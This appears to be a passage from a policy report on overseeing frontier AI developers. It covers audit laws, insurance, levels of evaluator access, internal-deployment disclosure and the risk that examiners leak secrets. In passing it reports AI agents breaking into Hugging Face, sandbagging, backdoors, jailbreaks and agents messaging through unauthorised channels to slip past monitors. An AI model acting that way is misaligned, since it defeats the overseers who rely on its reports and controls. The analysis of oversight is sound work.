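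The plan would not do much for security either. Officials would see fewer secrets, but the new body would have early access to every developer's models. Nguyen and his co-authors had this kind of body in mind when they warned about espionage. They add that tests of frontier models would soon produce findings that are themselves a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. Officials would probably want to see those findings and might want to classify them.

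Their other main concern is that developers now grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time, so evaluators can examine only what the company allows. Hassabis's plan would partly address this, because a developer that refused access would eventually be unable to release its model. A company could still refuse to show models it used only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

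Industry funding also creates a conflict of interest. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, though public members can acquire conflicting interests too. Nguyen and his co-authors still think a body inspired by FINRA could be reasonable. They would fund its safety standards entirely from outside the industry and have the companies pay for shared testing tools.

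### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI article proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk can lose its own money, so it has a reason to examine developers carefully and charge careless ones more. The government would mostly need to confirm that each developer had enough coverage, and could leave the review of confidential model information to the insurers.

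Some of this pressure might arise without a law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now promotes independent audits, told Fortune (2026) in January that insurers, investors or large business customers could push developers to accept audits.

A developer could also insure itself through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that regulators could make these bonds compulsory. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a regular return, much like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, the investors lose money, which can then go towards the damage. The nuclear and offshore drilling industries already have to show that they can pay for accidents.

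Some losses would be too large for private insurers, who normally pay only up to the policy limit. Trout (2024) therefore proposes a government scheme that developers would have to join if they trained models above a certain size. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its "effective compute", which usually means computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. Officials could calculate this without holding the weights, but the efficiency of a developer's methods is itself a valuable trade secret. A fee based on compute alone would also be the same for careful and reckless developers who used the same amount.

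The biggest difficulty with insurance is that insurers may not understand the risk any better than officials do. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use, how customers manage those models, or whether the safeguards customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but not make customers reduce it. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, however, and a law could give insurers much better access to the few companies that develop frontier models. An insurer that covered several of these developers would then hold secrets from each of them.

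Developers would also have a reason to hide near misses that might raise their premiums. An insurer can often refuse to pay a customer who concealed something important. That encourages honesty, but a refusal could leave the victims without compensation.

### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois and California, like Connecticut, have passed laws that rely on private auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026.

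| Law | What reaches the state | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's act, with audits from 2028 | A redacted audit report, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Model weights, code, logs and anything the developer may redact from the audit report |
| California's SB 813, with rules due by 2028 | Verifiers' qualifications, methods and funding, with redactions | What a verifier finds out about a particular model |
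| California's AB 1405, in force from 2029 | Auditors' registration details and complaints about them | The audit report, unless officials need it to investigate the auditor |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, and much of that compliance depends on a safety framework the company writes itself. The audit is therefore closer to checking whether a lab followed its own commitments than to Fathom's crash test.

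The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying and note-taking. These rules protect secrets well, but they leave the auditor with less evidence if the company later disputes a finding. The act also does not mention a right to interview staff.

The developer decides what to redact before the report goes to the state. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it normally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can show them a redacted copy. The act keeps any unredacted copy that reaches the state out of public records, but the audit rules give officials no right to demand one, so they will find it hard to tell whether a deletion hides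 a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The auditor would know, but the act does not require the auditor to warn anyone outside the company.

Developers do have to report critical safety incidents directly, but the definition is narrow. A break-in that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe counts only if the model deceived its developer to evade its controls and this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified. Reports go to the state attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency, which is unlikely to have specialists in AI training. Either office may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks, so reporting to a state gives only limited protection to a developer that fears the White House.

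Breaking the audit rules carries a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first fine would be about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Bad publicity may matter more, since the developer must publish a summary of the findings and the redacted report.

SB 813 gives the state much less information. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California will approve expert verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. Each verifier will send the state a yearly report on its methods, independence and funding, which need not contain any findings about a model. Under the version that the Institute for Law & AI article describes, a developer that met a verifier's standards could have earned protection from lawsuits. Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.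 A developer that volunteers for an audit therefore gains fairly little and risks creating a damaging document that a court might later make it hand over.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check compliance with California law must register and give the company they audit a report listing any important gaps in their evidence or access. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and officials can obtain relevant information if somebody accuses an auditor of misconduct. The law does not require auditors to tell the state if they find a serious danger.

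Before the bill passed, the legislature also weakened some of the auditors' incentives to be frank. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The signed law bars the individuals on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it. The earlier version also limited what auditors could disclose about a client but expressly allowed them to answer official inquiries from regulators. The signed law omits both provisions, which leaves more to the contract between the auditor and the developer.

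More requirements may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If California makes audits compulsory, it will have to decide whether state officials should read the reports.

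## How much information each safety question requires

The more questions outsiders can answer by testing a model, the less often a government needs the company's confidential information. State officials, for example, would not need to read an audit report if they could learn the same things by testing the model themselves. Fathom's comparison with a crash test assumes that officials can learn a great deal from testing, but supporters of embedded evaluators and government examiners doubt this.

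### What each kind of access can reveal

Black-box access means only sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. It is good for proving that a danger exists. For example, a tester can show that a model will explain how to make a weapon without knowing how the company trained it. Black-box access is much worse for proving that a danger is absent, because nobody can try every input.

If evaluators give a model 10,000 randomly chosen requests and get no harmful answers, they can be 95 percent confident only that it answers fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such requests harmfully. If users send 100 million similar requests a day, the model could still give up to about 30,000 harmful answers daily. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, and any realistic number of random tests could miss a backdoor that only one phrase activates.

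What evaluators can learn depends heavily on which version of the model they get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to several special versions as black-box access, including copies from different stages of training and copies without safety training. It also includes being able to turn off the filters that screen requests and answers, and to see the raw chain of thought. The chain of thought can show whether a model that failed a test lacked the knowledge or refused to use it.

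Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on the evaluator's own data). Evaluators may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only outputs would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could measure the likelihood of that answer directly.

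White-box access lets evaluators inspect or modify everything inside the model. For example, they can look for internal signs of lying, or change the model's internal state to see whether hidden behaviour appears. They can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A skilled evaluator might still use what they see to reconstruct parts of the model. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of its size and design.

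Contextual access covers what surrounds the model, such as documents, staff, logs, training data and procedures. The tools a company builds around a model can greatly improve its performance, so a tester with only the bare model may underestimate it. Contextual access can correct that error. But the reliability of a document depends on who wrote it. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR had no evidence with which to check it.

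One kind of access can't simply replace another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that evaluators would find it very hard to detect backdoors through black-box tests, even if they had all the training data. Nobody could tell from a model's internals, either, whether the staff on call would respond to an alert.

### The case against relying on black-box tests

The best-known statement of this view is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and his co-authors. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues summarise it, black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), while white-box access gave evaluators many more methods to try. In response to security concerns, Casper's group argued that companies could protect their models with technical, physical and legal safeguards.

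Later experiments on models with public weights have supported the main claim. Researchers who altered a model's internals found dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour that questioning the model had missed. White-box methods have also helped detect possible sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

There is less evidence about the closed models that companies and governments are arguing over. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. That may have changed, since one of OpenAI's agreements in November was with Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internals. Casper co-wrote the January paper, so its support for his earlier argument is not independent.

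The best evidence from closed models comes from access that fell short of white-box. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes non-public versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers found further weaknesses and that the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. This shows that deeper access can be useful, but it doesn't show how many of the weaknesses black-box testers would have found anyway.

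Sometimes evaluators need only more time with the right version of a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked. AISI could have examined it with ordinary black-box access, which OpenAI could have provided without revealing any more secrets, although it might have had to delay the release.

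### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

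| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box access, including versions without safety training or filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of the safety filters | Adds full white-box access |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the company's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests and details of safeguards | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of how the company tested the model | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the rules on which staff can reach which systems |
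| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Practice has often fallen short of the first level. Some outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is usually only enough time to find obvious problems, because evaluators cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that fail. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

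Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies could offer the second level of access now with little security risk. Their levels are useful for negotiating access, but are based partly on what companies were already known to provide. A "state of the art" level can therefore still be too low to answer an overseer's question.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, instead grades how much confidence an audit can justify. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

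A list of access rights doesn't show whether an auditor can check that the logs are complete or has to trust the company. METR and Redwood, for example, could tell that their transcripts from OpenAI were incomplete. The right to read those transcripts would have been less useful to an auditor who couldn't notice the gaps.

### Four questions and the access they need

The table below applies these distinctions to four questions that a government might reasonably ask.

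| Question | Least access that answers it | What stays uncertain | Does the overseer need a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public model give dangerous biological help? | Black-box access to the exact version on release, with expert testers | Whether attackers will find a method the testers missed, and whether the help would work in a laboratory | No |
| Could it do so without its safeguards? | Black-box access to a version without filters or safety training, plus fine-tuning for a firmer answer | Whether the model is hiding its abilities, and whether better tools or further training would bring out more | No, the developer can run the altered model |
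| Are the weights protected as promised? | Contextual access, including staff access rules, logs, interviews and permission to attempt a break-in | Undiscovered weaknesses, dishonest insiders and changes after the inspection | No, and an extra copy would give thieves another target |
| How far is AI speeding up the company's own research? | Contextual access, with regular figures and a right to check them against internal records | How much faster research is going as a result | No |

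Outsiders can answer much of the first question without the company's secrets, but they need experts who can tell whether an answer is accurate and dangerous. Whether a correct answer would help an amateur succeed in a laboratory is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to study what people manage to do with the model's help, because examining the model's internals would not settle it.

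The second question matters because safeguards can fail, and because someone who stole the weights could train the safeguards away. A black-box test of the unprotected model gives a first answer. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the worst case because it can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging have good reason to ask for white-box access as well, but they can still work on the developer's computers.

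Testing the model doesn't help answer the third question, because a model gives the same answers after its weights have leaked. The overseer has to look at the company's security arrangements, which are also sensitive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues put the rules on staff access in their third and most demanding level. The dilemma is therefore worst for this question, even though answering it doesn't require any access to the model.

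None of the four questions gives a government a good reason to hold the weights, which weakens the case for letting it demand them, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would. Officials might want to run a model on their own computers to keep classified test questions from the developer. Protecting the government's secrets is a reasonable concern, but there may be other ways to do it.

### What written reports can achieve

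The fourth question is about internal deployment, and written reports are the least intrusive way to begin answering it. California already requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out that its law does not specify what developers must disclose about the deployments themselves. They propose asking what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and who is responsible.

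Some of the questions are quite precise. For example, a company would say how long its models usually work without human direction, what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested its models' ability to consistently fool their monitors. The proposal covers any model that does important work inside the company, including one that the public can also use. Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use, so it would miss a public model that was also helping to train its successor.

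Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and sharing sensitive details only with regulators or trusted third parties. Publishing an exact figure for the computing power devoted to internal models could reveal a new project to competitors or prompt them to speed up their own automation, so the public could be shown a broad trend instead. Some companies already volunteer such information. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Mythos Preview model had made staff about four times as productive on average.

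Such a figure is hard to interpret, however. Researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, so research overall may speed up much less. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It recommends collecting better indicators, but warns that an extreme acceleration might still be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Even an overseer with access to all of a developer's files would have this problem.

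DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported in October that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to make disclosure compulsory. The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would do this by adapting the reports that public companies file with the SEC. The largest developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their research. They would also report any significant change within four business days of discovering it.

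ARI prefers measures that somebody can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies could also report their own estimates of how many hours of researchers' work AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. This is sensible because computers keep records of what they run, while an estimate of hours replaced depends on a guess about how long a person would have taken. But the company would still have to classify its work as autonomous or supervised, and a manager who wanted a low figure might count an agent as supervised because an employee had glanced at its results.

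Each report would also describe how closely people supervise the work. A company could truthfully claim that a person had approved every change an AI made, even if that person had to approve 400 in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. ARI would ask whether supervisors can assess the work properly given its volume and speed, and whether people can intervene before the company uses the results. Those answers require judgement, so a company could slant them more easily than a count.

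Developers could face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, which would discourage lying. Those that corrected honest mistakes would be protected, and no developer would be penalized merely for a truthful disclosure. If a report raised concerns, the government could examine the company's records or send an accredited verifier to do so. This follow-up is essential because the government could otherwise only compare the company's statements with each other.

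OpenAI seems to accept part of the argument for disclosure. In September it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company's view that transparency about specific risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the public also needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies. But OpenAI judged for itself that it had built such a system, and ARI's examiners could check claims of that sort.

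A written report cannot include what its writers don't know, even if they are honest. For example, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire could not have included the weaknesses that METR found in the company's monitoring.

### The things nobody thinks to ask about

The main objection to choosing the least access that answers each question is that overseers must already know the question, and some of the worst problems are surprises. In June 2026 a careful regulator might well have asked about all four subjects in the table, but it would probably not have asked whether agents in a cybersecurity test were passing one another messages through an unauthorised channel.

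Security rules can make this problem worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention least-privilege access, a common precaution that limits evaluators to the information their role requires. It is a good way to prevent leaks, but someone must know in advance what the role requires. For example, an evaluator allowed to read only the biological test results will not come across alarming evidence in the cybersecurity logs.

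An overseer could instead ask for a random sample of records, but a sample can easily miss rare events. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. If each involved only one run, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. To find such cases reliably, an overseer would need to search the whole collection with automated tools, which requires much broader access than any of the four questions seemed to need.

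Supporters of narrow access can answer that the overseer could start with written reports and black-box tests, then get more access if something looked wrong. ARI's plan works partly like this, since incident reports and whistleblowers could lead to a fuller examination. This approach would protect secrets most of the time, and it would probably work for problems that leave a visible sign. It would do less about problems like Anthropic's break-ins, which nobody noticed at the time.

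The objection to narrow access does not justify unlimited access. An overseer with access to everything can also miss things, as OpenAI's own staff did, and every extra file adds to what could leak. A company could let an overseer search all its logs on the company's computers, without letting the overseer copy anything or access the weights. That would deal with many of the surprises that worry critics, while exposing much less information than letting the overseer take copies.

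### A comparison that could settle the argument

The two sides could test part of their disagreement by having separate teams judge the same model with different levels of access. One team would have black-box access and the basic information in Access Level 1, while the other would have white-box access and the full internal reports in Access Level 3. Both would need similar skills and the same amount of time, since otherwise the second team might find more just because it had worked longer. Each would write down its conclusions before seeing the other's.

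The second team's extra findings matter if they would change a decision, such as whether to release the model or add a safeguard. Many minor findings would not justify much additional risk to the company's secrets. The comparison should also count false alarms, because a team with more information has more ways to misread it. The teams could then swap levels of access and assess a second model, to check whether one team was simply more skilled.

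Nobody knows how many flaws both teams have missed in a real model, so the developer could include some models in which it had inserted a hidden flaw. The organisers could then count how often each team found it. Artificial flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the trial would need both kinds of model.

A similar trial could compare written reports with oversight from inside the company. For three months, one team would receive only the filings that ARI proposes, while another worked in the developer's offices with access to its logs and staff. If both teams reached the same conclusions about internal deployment in several such trials, the greater intrusion would be hard to justify. If the second team kept finding serious problems that the filings had left out, companies would struggle to argue that reports were enough.

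## Whether government staff add more leak and espionage risk than companies already carry

An overseer who works in a developer's offices learns more than one who only reads its filings, and so could leak more. But every developer already trusts engineers, managers and contractors with its secrets. The case for keeping government staff out therefore depends on how much they would add to the existing risk.

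A secret can get out through a government in four ways. A careless official can lose it, someone can leak it on purpose, a foreign intelligence service can recruit a person with access, or an outsider can break into the agency's computers. The first three risks grow with the number of people who read the secret, while the fourth depends mainly on whether the agency keeps a copy.

### Careless officials and deliberate leakers

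In October 2016 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the national bank regulator, told Congress that a former employee had copied more than 10,000 records onto two thumb drives before retiring in November 2015. The OCC noticed the download many months later and asked for the drives back, but the former employee could not find them. The files were encrypted, and the OCC had no evidence that anyone had misused them.

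Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Government examiners who moved between developers could do the same. The paper considers leaks by outsiders unlikely, but this is a judgement that isn't based on a count of leaks.

While working as a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Charles Littlejohn deliberately copied Donald Trump's tax returns and gave them to The New York Times. He also gave the news organisation ProPublica tax data on thousands of the richest Americans. He pleaded guilty in October 2023 to one count of disclosing tax information without authorisation, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. The IRS later said the leak affected more than 400,000 taxpayers, many of them businesses.

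Littlejohn worked for a private firm, so using licensed verifiers or outside experts in place of officials may not remove the risk of leaks. A dispute over whether a company was endangering the public could give any of these people a motive to leak. A leak might do some good if it exposed a danger the company was hiding, but the leaker alone would judge whether the material could also help attackers.

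### An alleged spy at the Federal Reserve

John Rogers, a senior adviser to the Federal Reserve Board, had access to restricted information about monetary policy. In January 2025 prosecutors charged him with conspiring to steal trade secrets for China's benefit and with lying to investigators, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*. In February 2026 a jury acquitted him of the conspiracy and convicted him only of making a false statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison.

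The jury did not find that Rogers had conspired to steal secrets for China, but prosecutors still describe him as a source for Chinese spies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, he began a secret relationship with a Chinese intelligence operative in 2017 and passed on information in hotel rooms while pretending to teach classes. Prosecutors say he received university professorships and money in return. When investigators asked in 2020 whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board, he answered "Never," which his conviction suggests was untrue.

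A proven case of recruitment has to come from outside financial regulation. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She held a security clearance there and spied for Cuba until her arrest in 2001. She pleaded guilty the next year and received a 25-year sentence. Vetting did not stop Montes, and an AI regulator could not expect it to stop every spy.

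### The break-in at the bank regulator

The OCC also had the most relevant computer breach, because the hackers reached material that its examiners used. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year*, report that the hackers could read the email of about 103 people. According to a draft letter to Congress, there were roughly 150,000 messages, going back to May 2023.

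Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed the activity on 11 February 2025 and warned the agency. The intruder had used an account with administrator privileges, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives. The agency disabled the account the next day, but by then the access had lasted about 21 months. In April, it was still unclear who was responsible, according to press reports.

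In its April notice to Congress, the OCC said the emails included "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of banks. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to fix "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" that had contributed to the breach. The agency supervised 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), so one compromised account at such an agency can expose information about many competing companies.

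Banks also send the OCC reports on their own security weaknesses. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two months after the breach was discovered, the agency had not told banks whether the intruder had read any of these reports. Some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. An AI developer in the same position would not know whether to rebuild its defences.

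JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by pausing electronic sharing with the OCC. S&P Global cited media reports that Bank of America had also paused some sharing. Advisers told S&P Global that banks could use paper or flash drives instead, though less efficiently. Flash drives had already gone missing in an earlier OCC incident. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision than its peers, kept sharing electronically.

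Banks are legally obliged to open their affairs to examiners, yet some stopped sending information to the OCC electronically once they no longer trusted its computers. David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the agency, said the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". A breach at an AI regulator could therefore damage oversight as well as expose secrets. However, the OCC said its on-site examiners still had access to the information they needed.

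Shortly before, in December 2024, the Treasury Department had disclosed a separate breach in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers entered its network through an outside supplier and reached some unclassified documents. So foreign states do attack economic agencies, though nobody has shown that one attacked the OCC.

### What developers have lost

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than two thousand pages of the company's confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023 by uploading them to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology.

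Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google identification card to make it look as though Ding was working from his office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government.

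On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The OpenAI case is more recent and so far consists of allegations. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge is not espionage, although officials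 who announced the arrest spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats.

According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room, where the company often discussed unpublished research and its dealings with government. The recorder had been there for about two days when staff found it. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* adds that security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his identification. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

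The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its employees and directors at the time, but not the public or the FBI.

Within a few years, developers have had an insider theft, a computer breach and an alleged bugging, all without government examiners on their premises. None of the three is known to have involved the theft of model weights.

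### How well developers protect their weights

The most detailed public study of this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment before it arrives. They also defined five levels of security. A developer at the first level can probably stop amateurs, and one at the third can probably stop criminal syndicates and hostile insiders. The fifth level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

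Nevo and colleagues judged that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to get there. Keeping all government staff away from a developer's secrets would make that help harder to give. But the study also advised developers to keep their weights on a few tightly controlled systems, and giving an agency its own copy would go against that advice.

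RAND's scale describes what good security looks like, but the study did not rate named companies. Evidence since then of how secure companies are is mostly indirect. When Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights in May 2025, it did not claim to be safe from state programmes that specifically targeted it. Eighteen months later it was still working to improve that protection.

Attackers also have better tools now. Mint mentions reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held emergency briefings with bank executives in spring 2026 about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nevo and colleagues wrote before AI agents could do this, so a defence that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not be enough now.

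Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November elections that it "seems entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, he argued, it has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government does. He gave no evidence, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. If he is right, excluding American examiners does little to keep those models from China. A copy held by an agency could still add a new risk, because criminals or other states might steal it.

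Some of a model's abilities can also be copied without stealing its weights. This is done through distillation, which means training another model on its answers, and it requires neither an insider nor a break-in. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people at a developer can read a secret, and each independently has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one leak.

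| Who holds the secret | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1,000 company insiders | 9.5% |
| The insiders and 20 examiners who are equally likely to leak | 9.7% |
| The insiders and 20 examiners who are ten times as likely to leak | 11.3% |
| The insiders, 20 ordinary examiners and an agency copy with a 5% yearly chance of a breach | 14.2% |

On these numbers, twenty ordinary examiners add about 0.2 percentage points to the risk, and the stored copy adds another 4.5. It would take more than 500 additional ordinary examiners to add as much risk as the copy. For the copy to add as little risk as the twenty examiners, the agency would have to lose it only about once in 500 years.

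The examiners' advice on security might also offset the risk they add. If it made each insider 2 percent less likely to leak, that would cancel the risk from twenty ordinary examiners. If the examiners were ten times as likely to leak, the reduction would have to be 20 percent. With twenty ordinary examiners and a stored copy, the insiders' leak rate would have to fall by more than half.

Examiners add proportionally more risk when very few people know a secret. If only 20 employees can read it, the yearly chance of a leak is 0.2 percent, and 20 ordinary examiners would double that to 0.4 percent. A company would have reason to object to the doubling, even though the risk would still be small. Adding the agency copy would raise the chance of a leak to 5.4 percent, so the copy matters even more than it does for a widely known secret.

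The example leaves out how much damage each leak does. Most employees see only part of a company's work, while an examiner might see the results of many teams, or of several companies. One examiner's leak could be worse than one engineer's, and a foreign intelligence service might try harder to recruit the examiner. The tenfold rate in the table is a crude allowance for the extra recruitment only.

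Treating the two leak risks as independent is also a simplification. If the company and the agency used the same faulty software, one attacker might get into both. The agency's copy would then add less to the chance of a leak than the table shows, because the attacker might have stolen the secret from the company anyway.

### Why the known cases do not give true rates

Counting known cases would not give reliable replacements for the invented numbers, because the public record includes only thefts that somebody discovered. The OCC's intruder went unnoticed for 21 months and Montes for sixteen years, and other spies may never be caught.

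Not all discovered cases become public, either. US law required the OCC to notify Congress of a major incident, while OpenAI was able to keep its 2023 breach private for more than a year. So governments may look worse than companies partly because they have to disclose more.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a case. Prosecutors charged Ding, who had worked for a developer, with economic espionage, and Rogers, who had worked for a government, with conspiracy, so a count of accusations would include both men. A count of spying convictions that still stand would include neither, and a count of proven thefts would include only Ding.

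Even an accurate count of leaks from banks or tax offices might be a poor guide to the risk in frontier AI, because different information attracts different people. Tax returns attract journalists and blackmailers, advance knowledge of interest rates is worth money to traders, and model weights would interest a state that wants to catch up in AI. An intelligence service might put far more effort into stealing weights than into stealing a bank's examination file. Calculating a leak rate also requires knowing how many people had access and for how long, which neither Google nor the OCC has made clear in these cases.

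Better records would list how many people at each agency and developer could read each kind of secret, and for how long. They would also list every confirmed or suspected loss, whether or not it led to a prosecution, along with when it began and when and how someone noticed it. Agencies and companies would have to use the same definitions. Both could also hire people to attempt thefts and record how many of the attempts they caught, which would give some idea of how many real thefts they were missing.

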